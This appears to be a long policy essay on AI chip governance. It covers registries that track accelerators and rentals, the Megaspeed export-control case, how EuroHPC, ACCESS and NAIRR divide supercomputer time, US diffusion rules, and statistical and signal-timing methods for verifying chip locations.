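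Shavit's scheme depends on a complete directory of chips and their owners, because the inspectors draw their random sample from it. Suppose a developer has 10,000 chips and uses 1,000 of them for a forbidden run. If the directory lists all 10,000 and the inspectors pick 50 at random, they have a better than 99 per cent chance of picking at least one of the 1,000. If those 1,000 are missing from the directory because a reseller never reported selling them, the inspectors cannot pick any of them.

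### Following 10,000 accelerators

Accountants check a warehouse by comparing what should be there with what is there, and a registry can do the same for every holder:

expected stock = opening stock + receipts − shipments − losses

Suppose a maker sells 10,000 H100s to a server builder in Taiwan. The builder puts eight in each server and sells most of the servers to a reseller in Singapore, which sells them to a cloud firm in Johor, Malaysia. All the companies have the licences they need. At the end of the quarter, the registry has these figures:

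| Holder | Opening stock | Received | Shipped and confirmed | Lost or scrapped | Expected stock | Counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maker | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Server builder | 0 | 10,000 | 9,600 | 24 | 376 | 376 |
| Reseller | 0 | 9,600 | 8,800 | 0 | 800 | 480 |
| Cloud firm | 0 | 8,800 | 0 | 8 | 8,792 | 8,792 |

The builder damaged 24 chips during assembly and kept 376 as spares. The cloud firm lost an eight-chip server to a coolant leak. Only the reseller's figures don't balance. It should have 800 chips but has 480, so 320 are missing.

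The reseller says it shipped 1,140 servers, and the cloud firm has confirmed 1,100. The other 40 hold all 320 unconfirmed chips. Because the reseller listed each chip when it shipped the servers, registry staff know which ones to look for. The freight company reports that Malaysian customs officers are holding 30 of the servers over a paperwork error. Customs releases the servers five days later, and the cloud firm confirms their 240 chips, leaving 80 unconfirmed.

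The other ten servers went to a different address in Johor, where someone signed for them on behalf of a company with no account at the registry. The reseller says the company is a sister company of the cloud firm, which the cloud firm denies. The registry leaves the 80 chips in the reseller's name, marks them as unaccounted for and passes the delivery note to Malaysian investigators. If one of the chips later turns up in a repair shop, the registry can use its number to trace it to this shipment.

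The reseller could have made the count match by putting 80 unreported second-hand H100s in its warehouse, but their identifiers would have been wrong. An inspector could have caught the substitution by checking a sample of the chips.

In 2025, Singapore's authorities investigated servers that had gone on to Malaysia and that they thought might contain Nvidia chips. According to Fortune's *Singapore probes potential fraud in Nvidia AI chip shipments* (2025), the minister K. Shanmugam said he did not know whether Malaysia was the final destination, and Singapore had to ask Malaysia and the United States for information. If each recipient had confirmed the transfer, officials would at least have known who last acknowledged having the servers.

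### How nuclear accountants treat a gap

States that have safeguards agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) use the same equation to account for uranium and plutonium. If a plant's physical count is lower than its records show, the difference is called "material unaccounted for". States report changes in stock within 30 days of the end of the month in which they occur, so a seven-day limit for chips would be much tighter.

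At a nuclear plant that handles powders or liquids, the recorded and measured amounts almost never match exactly, because scales are imperfect and some material sticks to pipes. Inspectors have to judge whether measurement error could explain the difference. Chips are easier to account for because they come in whole numbers and each has its own identifier. They are more like the sealed fuel assemblies stored at a power station, where the expected difference is zero and a missing assembly needs an explanation.

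Accelerators can be harder to track than nuclear material because they pass through ordinary resellers, whereas nuclear material stays in a fairly small number of licensed plants. But a single gap in the records matters less for chips. The IAEA treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, while nobody could train a leading AI model on 80 H100s in a reasonable time. Small gaps can still amount to a large loss. If a registry oversaw five million chips and let every holder lose 0.2 per cent without explanation, 10,000 could vanish, which is CNAS's lowest estimate for the number smuggled in 2024. The registry should therefore add up small gaps by reseller, freight company and beneficial owner before dismissing any of them.

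### Chips that break or disappear

Owners would also have to report chips that were lost, stolen, destroyed or damaged beyond use. Large losses should be rare, since owners have good reason to guard such valuable chips. A company that upgrades its cluster will normally sell the old chips. The main exceptions are organisations such as intelligence agencies, which may prefer to destroy hardware that has held secrets.

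An owner could easily get a chip off the register before smuggling it by falsely reporting it destroyed. The registry could require a second party to confirm scrapping, as with a sale. The owner would send the chip to the maker or an approved recycler, who would check the identifiers and confirm the destruction. An agency that insisted on shredding its own chips could let an inspector watch.

If a chip is too badly damaged to respond to an electronic challenge, the recycler can identify it only by the board's label and the markings on the package, and the label could have come from another board. The registry should therefore compare each owner's losses with those of other owners running the same model. A cloud firm might lose twice as many chips as similar firms through bad luck, but losing ten times as many would justify a visit. The registry should keep the entries for lost and stolen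 chips open indefinitely so that it can recognise any that reappear.

### Renting by the hour

Renting out a chip doesn't change its holder or location, so the registry needs a separate record of each rental, with the tenant, the number and type of chips, and the start and end dates. If the parties have not agreed an end date, the cloud firm would leave it blank and fill it in later. The firm would report a new rental within a week of the start, and would also report any extension or early end.

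This works for long leases, but hourly rentals would produce too many entries to file by hand. With the 240 late chips, the Johor cloud firm has 9,032 H100s in 1,129 servers. If customers rented one server at a time for six hours on average, the firm would make about 1.6 million rentals a year. A customer could authorise the firm's software to add rentals to its registry account automatically, much as people let one website use their account on another. For small customers, the firm could report monthly totals and keep the details in case an investigator needed them.

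Rentals have a separate balance, measured in chip-hours. Over 30 days, 9,032 chips can supply about 6.5 million chip-hours. Suppose the cloud firm reports that one large tenant used 4,000 chips for the whole month, or 2.88 million chip-hours, and that other customers used 2.9 million. That leaves about 720,000 for repairs and idle time, which is plausible. If the firm's invoices added up to seven million chip-hours, it would have to be running at least 690 chips that were not on the register. An implausibly large idle share might mean that the firm had left a customer out of its report.

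The registry should record a tenant's peak number of chips as well as its total hours. A tenant with 4,000 H100s for a month could perform at most about 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the abandoned BIS reporting proposal. A thousand hobbyists might together use as many chip-hours without training anything of interest to a regulator.

Tenants can also resell capacity. If the tenant with 4,000 chips is a broker, it might rent 1,500 to one customer, 1,200 to another and 1,000 to a third, and use 300 itself. The cloud firm sees only one tenant, so the broker should file its own rentals under the original rental, and the registry can check that they add up to no more than 4,000 chips. This rule would cover arrangements like Datasection's with its Tokyo partner. It would not affect a broker outside the registry's jurisdiction unless the cloud firm refused to rent to brokers that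 do not file.

### What cloud firms can find out about their customers

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that cloud firms should act as intermediaries between AI developers and regulators. They would keep records of large customers' use, verify those customers' identities and, in some cases, cut off those that broke the rules. The paper compares cloud firms with banks, which must identify their customers and keep records to prevent money laundering, and with airlines, which check passengers' identities and sometimes refuse to let them board.

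Cloud firms already have most of the necessary information, because they know whom they bill and how heavily each customer uses the hardware. Heim and colleagues think a firm could probably use such non-confidential data to tell whether a customer was training a large model or running a finished one, and how much computing it had used. The firm would need access to the customer's code and data to tell what data the customer was training on or whether it had run a particular safety test. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that classifying jobs in a way that resists deliberate evasion still needs research.

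They also want the rules to cover companies that run their own data centres, so that a developer cannot avoid them by calling its use internal. A register would list Google as both the holder and the tenant of the same cluster. Their proposal leaves out services that only give access to a finished model, such as chatbots, whose users are not renting chips in any useful sense.

The US government took a partial step towards recording rentals with President Biden's executive order, since revoked, which told cloud firms to identify foreign customers and report those that trained very capable models. Heim and colleagues wanted to extend these requirements to American customers above a high threshold. They also warned that AI developers might move to countries with weaker rules. This is a serious objection to any rental register that covers only a few countries, because customers who rent chips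 can switch data centres within a day, even though the chips themselves are hard to move.

### Chinese customers and the US rule of November 2026

Under its rule on remote access, BIS expects suppliers to keep records of a foreign data centre's customer checks, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). A supplier must also warn the data centre that it will need permission if it later begins a restricted use.

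Suppose the Johor cloud firm's 4,000-chip tenant turns out to have a parent company in Beijing. The tenant has access to about 63 million units of total processing performance, more than five times the limit of 12 million. If the firm signed the contract months after it bought the chips, BIS would treat the change of use as a transfer within Malaysia that needed a licence, even though no chip had moved. WilmerHale notes that whoever possesses the hardware must get the licence, even a data centre that had no part in importing it. Data centres already serving such customers have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to get one.

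The BIS rule also covers access through a broker, and Katten adds that it reaches customers who train or provide models for Chinese companies. The cloud firm therefore has to ask its tenants whom they work for, as well as who owns them. The only notable exemption is for systems that do nothing but recommend products or content, such as those of online shops, and the supplier has to tell BIS when it relies on the exemption.

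The limit applies to one data centre, or to several that share work as a single system. A Chinese company could therefore rent 700 H100s from each of three unconnected data centres, 2,100 in total, while staying just below the limit at each. No single supplier's records would show a problem, so only someone who could see all the rentals together would notice. This is a good argument for a central register.

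The monthly reports to the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) on chips going to American-owned companies in South-East Asia and Brazil must give the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, any further end users, the product, its performance, the quantity and the date. BIS can use these reports to calculate how many chips a company should have, but they do not include serial numbers, so BIS cannot tell one H100 from another.

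The rule's legal basis is disputed. According to WilmerHale, BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give it power over cloud access to controlled technology, apparently because it thought it needed a new law. ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026) reports that the House had passed the bill, introduced by Representative Michael Lawler, but it had not become law when BIS issued the rule. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027. Another bill that would limit remote access, the AI Overwatch Act, had a better chance of becoming law. In early December 2026, the journalist Eastland reported that congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress had not yet passed.

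BIS also claims that some of these rentals were illegal all along. Its October 2023 rule banned exports to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China, and BIS now reads those words as including exports of chips whose computing power such a company would rent. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) mocks the idea that the ban existed for three years without anyone noticing, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls BIS's claims about past rentals contestable. If BIS is right, a data centre may have to show how much of its capacity each customer used in 2024, because one test is whether a Chinese company used more than half. Old rental records could help a firm show that it complied, or be used as evidence that it didn't.

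### Megaspeed and the name on the account

Megaspeed International is a Singapore company that rents out computing power from data centres in South-East Asia, including to Chinese customers. A simple register would list it as a Singaporean holder with a Singaporean owner. The company spent roughly $2 billion on Nvidia's processors, according to a New York Times report cited in Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*.

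According to Thairath Online, which summarises reporting by Bloomberg, Megaspeed began as the Singapore subsidiary of 7Road, a Chinese gaming company. 7Road sold it to a British Virgin Islands company controlled by Megaspeed's founder, Huang Le. In November 2023 that company sold it to a Singapore shell company owned by Tan Yong Pong, and four days later Megaspeed became an official Nvidia cloud partner. Megaspeed ended 2023 with $5.7 million in cash and reportedly went on to spend about 350 times that amount.

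Tan is also the sole director. When The Straits Times visited his listed address, a family member said he did not live there and was believed to be based in China. None of this proves that he holds the company for someone else. Companies often buy equipment with loans or customers' deposits. But if a declaration named only Tan, the registry would not know who was paying for the chips.

Laws on beneficial ownership commonly require companies to name anyone with more than 25 per cent of the shares or votes. For large purchases of chips, a registry should also ask who is lending the money, who has paid in advance for capacity and who owned the company before. A lender or a dominant customer can have a good deal of control without owning any shares. The registry should mark these answers as declared until someone has checked them.

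US officials have confirmed an investigation of Megaspeed but have not announced any charges. Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations* describes a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice departments in November 2026. Commerce began investigating possible diversion in 2024 and asked Nvidia in May 2025 for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. The next month, Commerce agents inspected Megaspeed in Singapore with local police, and Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. The Justice Department later took over the criminal investigation.

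On 23 November 2026, the Commerce Department added Megaspeed to its Entity List, which restricts sales of American technology to named companies (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). A listing is an administrative decision and does not require a conviction. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. When the New York Times published its report, Nvidia denied that Megaspeed had ties to China.

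The press allegations combine two acts, sending chips to China and letting Chinese companies use chips that stayed abroad. Shipping restricted chips to China without a licence was clearly illegal, but many companies believed renting them out abroad was lawful. A register with separate entries for sales and rentals would help investigators work out which, if either, had happened.

The evidence for missing chips is a Bloomberg report, described in Ben's Bites' *Sources reveal inconsistencies in Megaspeed's chip inventory*, that Megaspeed had imported tens of thousands more chips than Nvidia saw when it checked the company's data centres. The chips may have been smuggled, but they may also have been in storage or at sites Nvidia did not visit. A letter from Senator Cotton's office repeats a press account that US officials found restricted chips still in their boxes at a Malaysian data centre.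 With a list of identifiers, the officials could have checked whether those boxes held some of the chips Nvidia had not seen.

The same letter describes chips reaching Megaspeed through a subsidiary of Inspur, a Chinese company under US sanctions. If that is right, Nvidia's sales records might have listed the subsidiary as the buyer, and investigators would have needed the subsidiary's records to find Megaspeed.

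Subsidiaries raise the same problem after a ban. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted in RedState's *Commerce Praises Lutnick While Dodging the Biggest Question in the Nvidia Scandal* (2026), said Megaspeed kept buying chips after Nvidia put it on the no-sell list. He also asked whether the ban covered two of its subsidiaries, Speedmatrix and PT Megaspeed International. The departments' statement addressed neither point. A registry that linked every account to its parent company could block the whole group at once, if the group had declared its subsidiaries.

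Singapore's investigators needed the transfer records too. RedState, a conservative news site, reports that they asked the United States for help tracing server shipments and, according to two people familiar with the case, received little. If the two countries had shared a register, Singapore could have looked up the last confirmed address of each server and sent someone there.

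## Dividing computing capacity between institutions

Governments own supercomputers and give researchers time on them, often for free. A government can also ration chips, as the United States planned to do with its exports in 2025. There are usually two steps, as with internet addresses: allocation to an institution or country, then assignment to particular projects or companies.

Unlike a block of register numbers, computing time cannot be saved for later, so the rules for allocating it have to deal with waste from idle accelerators as well as fairness.

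### Europe's shared supercomputers

The European Union and participating countries buy supercomputers together through the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking. Its machines include LUMI, Leonardo and Jupiter, according to *How to access European supercomputers in 2026* by IT4Innovations, the Czech supercomputing centre.

Time on a EuroHPC supercomputer is first divided according to funding. The European Union's share of the time is proportional to its share of the funding, according to a summary of the access policy by EuroHPC JU (2021). On the earlier machines this was 35 to 50 per cent of capacity, according to PRACE, a partnership of European supercomputing centres. The rest belongs to the countries that host the machine or helped to pay for it. Half of LUMI, for example, belongs to a consortium of countries led by Finland, which divide it according to their contributions.

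Each country then distributes its own time under its own rules. EuroHPC allocates the Union's time mostly through open calls, and independent experts judge the applications. According to EuroHPC JU's *Access to EuroHPC Systems*, the Union's share of time on machines bought after 2020 is open to universities, companies and public authorities anywhere in the EU and in countries associated with either of two EU funding programmes. A researcher whose government paid nothing towards a machine can therefore compete for time on it.

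Applicants for the largest projects have to do more work. A guide from the University of Stuttgart describes two "Extreme Scale" calls a year, for projects lasting up to a year. Applicants need a benchmark report showing that their program runs well on a large machine, and EuroHPC offers small amounts of computing time for running the benchmarks. The evaluation takes three months, which may suit a physicist planning a long simulation but is slow for an AI start-up.

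Some computing time goes to projects outside the open calls. The 2021 policy let EuroHPC's governing board grant a small percentage this way. In autumn 2026 the board endorsed the selection of Destination Earth, an EU project to simulate the planet, for access in 2027 and 2028, according to EuroHPC JU's published list of decisions.

Computing time on the next machines may be harder to divide. The European Commission has proposed "AI Gigafactories", in which the public would invest alongside industry. It says that researchers, public bodies, start-ups and established companies across the member states will have access under specific conditions. Industrial investors will presumably want computing time in return for their money. If the contribution rule applied to these investors too, the public share could be much smaller than on today's machines.

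### Credits and awards in the United States

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) funds a programme called ACCESS, which shares out time on computers run by universities and other research centres. It gives most projects credits instead of hours on a particular machine. The thresholds come from ACCESS's *Use credits*, and Jetstream2, one of the systems that researchers can use, lists what applicants must write:

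| Level | Credits | Application |
|---|---|---|
| Explore | Up to 400,000 | An abstract |
| Discover | Up to 1,500,000 | An abstract and a one-page description |
| Accelerate | Up to 3,000,000 | An abstract and a three-page description |
| Maximize | None, as awards are for specific machines | A full proposal |

Researchers can apply for the first three levels at any time. ACCESS reviews Maximize requests twice a year. In 2026 the second window ran from 15 June to 31 July for projects starting on 1 October, according to the University of Michigan's *Getting Started with the NSF ACCESS Program*.

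An ACCESS credit is worth roughly one hour on one core of an ordinary processor, and a GPU-hour takes more credits. According to ACCESS's *Credit Exchange and Calculator*, a project receives half of its credits at the start and the other half later. Researchers exchange their credits for time on whichever machines they choose, though the organisations that run the machines can turn projects down and change their own exchange rates. If an hour on an H100 took 60 credits, a Discover project with 1.5 million credits could get 25,000 hours, enough to run a server with eight H100s for about 130 days.

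A notice from ACCESS (2025) says that the lead researcher must belong to a US-based institution. All users need an email address from their own institution and can no longer use a Gmail account.

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) does similar work for AI. It began as a pilot in January 2024 and made its first 35 awards of computing time that May, according to the Department of Energy's *National AI Research Resource Pilot Awards First Round Access to 35 Projects* (2024). By September 2026, the pilot had supported more than 800 research projects and had over 25 private-sector partners, according to the NSF. The number of projects is a poor measure of capacity, since one large training run could use more computing time than hundreds of small experiments.

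The NAIRR pilot was due to expire in January 2026, but the NSF is making it permanent (Government Executive, 2026). A new operations centre will coordinate the computer owners, run the national portal and train users. The San Diego Supercomputer Center (2026) will lead it with the Texas Advanced Computing Center, on an award of $35 million over five years, or $7 million a year. The award pays for organising access to computers that others own, so NAIRR's capacity will depend heavily on what public centres and companies such as Nvidia and Microsoft continue to offer.

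### Dividing 74 million accelerator-hours

To see how the two steps work in numbers, suppose a central body and three countries jointly buy a machine with 10,000 H100s. Repairs, maintenance and gaps between jobs leave the accelerators available 85 per cent of the time. In a year of 8,760 hours, the machine supplies:

10,000 × 8,760 × 0.85 = 74,460,000 accelerator-hours

The operator keeps 5 per cent, or about 3.7 million hours, for urgent work and to make up for breakdowns. It allocates the other 70.7 million hours according to what each partner paid:

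| Institution | Share | Accelerator-hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| Central body | 40% | 28.3 million |
| Host country's research agency | 30% | 21.2 million |
| Second country's research agency | 20% | 14.1 million |
| Third country's research agency | 10% | 7.1 million |

Each institution then assigns its hours to projects. The host country's agency might give 9 million to a language model for medical records, 6 million to weather forecasting and 4 million to research on new materials. It would have 2.2 million left for small projects and first-time applicants.

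The medical project could use its 9 million hours by running 2,000 accelerators for about six months. It could also finish in six weeks on 9,000 accelerators, but the other institutions would have to agree to wait. An allocation therefore needs to limit both a project's total hours and the number of accelerators it can use at once.

Even the whole machine is small by the standards of the largest AI companies. A project that used every available hour for a year, with the chips running at 40 per cent of their theoretical speed, could perform about 10^26 operations. In 2024, BIS proposed that number as the threshold for requiring companies to report a training run.

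If the partners later add B200s, they should count an hour on a B200 as more than an hour on an H100. A B200 has about 2.3 times the total processing performance of an H100, so an hour on one could count as 2.3 H100-hours. The partners would need to adjust this rate for programs that depend more on memory than on arithmetic speed.

### Unused hours

The partners might want to let each other save hours for later, but the machine could not supply all the hours they might save. If every institution used only half of its hours in each of the first three quarters, they would begin the last quarter with 44 million hours left, and the machine can supply fewer than 19 million in three months.

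Issuing hours quarterly and letting most unused hours expire would prevent this. The host country's agency would receive about 5.3 million hours each quarter and could perhaps carry 10 per cent forward. If the agency had used little by mid-quarter and had no large run booked, the operator would offer its unused hours to others. The operator could encourage agencies to release hours early by replacing some of them from the reserve.

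Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago, already allocates time quarterly on some of its computers. Groups that have used up their hours can use a backfill queue, which fits jobs into gaps between other people's, according to the lab's *Fiscal Year 2026 Q2 Allocations*. On two of its clusters, a backfill job can run for at most 12 hours.

Leftover computing time can be very useful to small users. The Digital Research Alliance of Canada (2025) reports that many groups without a competitive award have used at least as much computing as the minimum for such an award. These groups do best with short jobs that need only a few processor cores. A large training run would benefit much less because, although it can save its progress and stop after 12 hours, it may then wait a long time for thousands of accelerators to be free at once.

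### Who goes first in the queue

An allocation sets how much each institution can use over a quarter, but when several jobs are waiting, the operator also needs a rule for which to start first. Many supercomputers use scheduling software called Slurm. Its developer gives a simple fair-share formula in SchedMD's *Classic Fairshare Algorithm*:

F = 2^(−usage ÷ share)

An institution's share is the fraction of the machine promised to it, and its usage is the fraction of recent computing it took. F lies between 0 and 1, and a higher value means higher priority. An institution that has used exactly its share gets 0.5.

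Suppose the host country's agency has a 30 per cent share but has taken 45 per cent of recent computing. The second country's agency has a 20 per cent share and has taken 10 per cent:

- Host country: F = 2^(−0.45 ÷ 0.30) = 2^(−1.5) = 0.35
- Second country: F = 2^(−0.10 ÷ 0.20) = 2^(−0.5) = 0.71

The second country's jobs would go first. If it had none waiting, the host country's jobs would still run, so the formula does not leave accelerators idle just because an institution has used too much.

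Slurm gives less weight to older usage. If the operator sets a half-life of one week, an hour used a week ago counts half as much as one used now. The host country's agency can therefore regain its priority by running less for a while. Past underuse also loses weight, so an institution that runs nothing for six months does not build up a claim to the whole machine.

The full formula also applies within each institution, where it adds part of the institution's usage to each user's own. In one of SchedMD's examples, two users have each run nothing. One gets a factor of only 0.125 because a colleague on the same account has used far more than the account's share. The other, who has no such colleague, gets 0.75. This keeps an institution from gaining time by adding new users, but it disadvantages a student who joins a busy laboratory. Slurm now defaults to a different method, Fair Tree, which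 ranks the institutions first and then the users within each.

SchedMD's *Multifactor Priority Plugin* lists fair-share as one of nine factors that can affect a job's priority, along with the job's size and how long it has waited. The scheduler considers jobs with an advance reservation before other jobs. A project that needed 9,000 of the 10,000 accelerators would probably have to reserve them, because otherwise it could wait a very long time for that many to be free at once.

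### Country caps in the diffusion rule

The US diffusion rule of January 2025 would have rationed chips instead of computing time. It would have put no cap on 18 close allies and kept the existing presumption against exports to countries under a US arms embargo. According to ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*, every other country would have had the same allocation of 790 million units of total processing performance for 2025 to 2027. That is about 50,000 H100s. A country could have doubled its allocation by signing an agreement to align its export controls, clean energy and technology security with those of the United States, according to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

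Under the framework described in BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), the bureau would normally have approved licences until a country reached its cap and then refused them. The announcement reserved none of a country's allocation for foreign governments, healthcare providers or local businesses, although the White House said the cap would leave room for them. If a cloud company had applied early for 40,000 H100s, everyone else in that country would have had to share the remaining 10,000.

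Companies could also apply for their own allocations. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* explains that chips bought under an ordinary licence would count against the country's cap, whereas a company approved as a "national validated end user" would have a separate allocation. The White House put the limit for such a company at 320,000 advanced GPUs, more than six times the basic cap for a country. The number of chips a country received would therefore have depended mostly on whether BIS approved any large companies there.

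"Universal" validated end users, from the United States and certain allies, could have built data centres in most of the world under one authorisation. They would have had to keep at least 75 per cent of their controlled chips in the United States and allied countries, and no more than 7 per cent in any single country outside that group. American companies would also have had to keep at least half in the United States. An American company with a million chips could have put 250,000 outside the group, but only 70,000 in any one country, so it would have needed at least four countries to use its full allowance.

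The AI Diffusion Rule, including its country caps, never took effect in practice. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but that month BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. BIS formally rescinded it only in November 2026, with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Holland & Knight note that the new rule also abolished the company authorisations and an exception for small orders. Nobody therefore knows whether the country caps would have spread chips more widely or simply started a race to apply first.

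### The draft tiers of March 2026

The Trump administration considered a different system in early 2026. On 5 March the Reuters journalists Alper and Nellis described a draft in which the conditions became stricter as an installation grew:

| Number of chips | Condition under discussion |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 1,000 | A licence, unless the exporter monitored the chips and the buyer used software to stop them joining a cluster |
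| Up to 100,000 | Assurances from the buyer's government |
| Up to 200,000 | Possible visits by US export-control officials |
| 200,000 or more | Investment in US AI data centres, or security guarantees |

These tiers would have covered allies as well. Saif Khan, a former Biden official, told Reuters that the rule could help stop diversion to China, but that its worldwide reach suggested the government wanted bargaining power over allies. The Commerce Department said it wanted to follow the model of its deals with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which had agreed to invest in the United States.

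The tiers put conditions on each installation, whereas the diffusion rule limited a country's total. Under the tiers, ten companies in one country might each have received 100,000 chips if their government gave the assurances. A company might also have avoided the strictest tier by splitting a large order among its subsidiaries.

*US Withdraws Plan to Further Burden Close Allies Wanting AI Chips* (Freifeld, 2026) reports that the department withdrew the draft on 13 March without giving a reason. A former official told Freifeld that the withdrawal probably reflected disagreements within the administration. Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026) reports that another official called the discussions preliminary. The November rule has neither country caps nor these tiers.

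### Choosing who gets what

Sharing capacity by need rewards applicants who exaggerate, even though it sounds like the fairest method. Canada's 2025 competition granted 84 per cent of the ordinary processor time requested. A research group that expected the same cut the next year could ask for 119 hours for every 100 it needed. If everyone did that and the supply stayed the same, the competition would grant only 71 per cent of the time requested, and the year after that the group would ask for 142 hours to get the same 100. Benchmark reports make exaggeration harder because reviewers can check how long a program takes. The central body could also compare each project's past requests with its use, and give less to projects that repeatedly left hours unused.

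Merit is a better test for projects than for countries, since experts can compare two proposals in biology more easily than they can rank Brazil against Thailand. Its main weakness is that it favors established groups, which have working programs, earlier results and colleagues who know how to write an application. Explore ACCESS gives newcomers a way in by requiring little more than an abstract, and the 2.2 million hours set aside in the worked example would do the same.

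EuroHPC's contribution rule gives countries a reason to pay for machines and leaves little to argue about once they have agreed on what each will pay. But it also gives the most computing time to countries that could probably have afforded their own machines. The Union's share of the time partly offsets this because researchers from countries that paid less can compete for it.

Equal shares, as in the diffusion rule's basic cap, are easy to explain but ignore size. The cap would have allowed India and Luxembourg about 50,000 H100s each, roughly one for every 29,000 people in India and one for every 13 in Luxembourg. Equal shares also encourage applicants to split, because a university whose departments each qualified for a basic award could collect several.

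Charging for compute discourages institutions from exaggerating their needs, but it favours the rich. The March 2026 draft would in effect have charged foreign countries for the largest orders by asking them to invest in American data centres. ACCESS credits avoid some of this unfairness because researchers receive them for their proposals and cannot buy more. Researchers still have to consider how many credits they spend, and an operator can steer some projects away from its busiest machine by raising that machine's exchange rate.

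A shared public machine should probably divide time between institutions according to what each contributed, reserve a share for those that could not contribute, and let experts choose the large projects. None of the five criteria prevents hoarding, so allocations should expire under all of them. Hoarding is harder to stop with chips. A company could buy all the chips allowed under its country's cap to keep competitors out and leave them in boxes, unless the licence required it to install them by a certain date.

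### Time is easier to take back than chips

Suppose the central body wants to give a country the use of 1,000 H100s for five years. At 85 per cent availability, the chips supply about 7.4 million accelerator-hours a year. The central body could export the chips or provide the same number of hours on its own machine. After a year, it discovers that the country has been using the capacity for a forbidden purpose.

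If the central body provided computing hours, it can close the accounts that afternoon and give the remaining 30 million hours to someone else. If it exported the chips, it can refuse further orders, but the country still has those 30 million hours and perhaps more, since the chips may last longer than five years. Getting the chips back would require the country's cooperation or a court that the country obeys. In either case, the central body cannot recover a model that the country has already trained and downloaded.

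Allocating computing time also lets officials change the rules gradually. When ACCESS tightened its eligibility rules in September 2025, it applied them only to new requests and left existing awards to expire. Changing the terms for installed chips is much more awkward. If a change of use means that accelerators need a new licence under the November 2026 rule, the owner can keep running them while it waits for a decision, or without applying at all.

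Relying on foreign computing time has a serious disadvantage for the recipient, because the provider can easily cut it off. A hospital system could lose its access in a diplomatic dispute, and its patients' data might have to leave the country. Many governments would therefore rather have fewer chips of their own than more hours on someone else's.

Leasing is a possible compromise. The supplier would own the chips and the country would house them, under a contract renewed every year. The data could stay in the country, and the supplier would have a clear legal right to reclaim the chips if the country broke the terms, although its technicians would still need to be let into the building to collect them.

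## Checking the register against the hardware

An inspector can visit a data centre and compare its chips with the entries in the register. Before an inspection, the registry has only compared one company's reports with another's, and these will agree if both companies make the same mistake. The registry can instead check remotely by having a computer signal the chips and time their replies. Electricity use, satellite images and customs records can also show that something is wrong, though they seldom show which chip is missing.

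### Counting chips on site

The inspector would bring a list of the chips registered at that address and pick some at random. The operator would have each selected chip sign a challenge with its private key, while the inspector checked that the chip was in the racks. In the earlier example, the reseller in Singapore should have had 800 chips but had 480. Ten chips picked at random from its list would have a more than 99 per cent chance of including a missing one.

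The inspector should then pick chips in the racks and look them up in the register. This finds unregistered chips, which the first check misses because it starts from the register and finds only entries without chips. Neither check will find a chip in a building that the inspector doesn't know about.

Operators should not know in advance when inspectors will come or which chips they will check. The Chip Security Act, the US bill on exported chips, would accept "periodic on-site audits or inventories" as one form of check. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that periodic visits need not be random or at short notice. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the objection is sound. Nuclear inspectors already make random visits at short notice.

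Site visits take a lot of labour. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (a think tank), recommends reserving them for high-risk exports. It also considers video walkthroughs directed by an auditor, which cost less but are easier for an operator to stage.

### How many chips to check

Inspectors can learn a good deal from a small sample. Suppose 1 per cent of the register's entries are false. A random check then has a 99 per cent chance of landing on a true entry, and the chance that 300 checks all do so is:

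0.99^300 = 0.049

The inspectors therefore have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one false entry. For other error rates, the number of checks is roughly three divided by the share of entries that are false:

| Share of entries that are false | Checks for a 95 per cent chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 29 |
| 1 per cent | 299 |
| 0.2 per cent | 1,497 |
| 0.01 per cent | 29,956 |

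If 1 per cent of registered chips are missing, 300 checks are almost as likely to find at least one of them in a register of five million entries as in one of 50,000. But 1 per cent of five million is 50,000 chips, five times CNAS's lowest estimate of the number smuggled in 2024. If only 10,000 of the five million were missing, inspectors would need about 1,500 checks to have the same chance of finding one.

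These figures assume that the inspectors draw chips at random from the whole register, which could mean travelling to hundreds of sites. Checking the same 300 chips at only ten sites, 30 at each, would reduce travel but make it easier to miss sites that don't exist. If the register lists 500 sites of equal size and five of them don't exist, ten random visits would have less than a 10 per cent chance of including one of the five. The inspectors would do better to visit more sites and check fewer chips at each, with extra visits to holders whose records already look odd.

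One false entry could also be a typing error, so the inspectors would have to check the rest of that holder's chips before they knew whether it was a mistake or a sign of smuggling.

### Timing a signal

For routine checks, a computer can test whether a chip is roughly where the register lists it. A trusted server in a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a challenge and times the reply. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, and the signal has to go there and back, so:

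maximum distance = round-trip time in milliseconds × 300 km ÷ 2

A chip that replies in one millisecond is at most 150 kilometres away. A check on one of the H100s in Johor could go like this:

1. The registry looks up the chip's address and chooses a landmark nearby, in Singapore.
2. The landmark sends the chip a new random number and notes the time.
3. The chip signs the number with its private key and sends it back.
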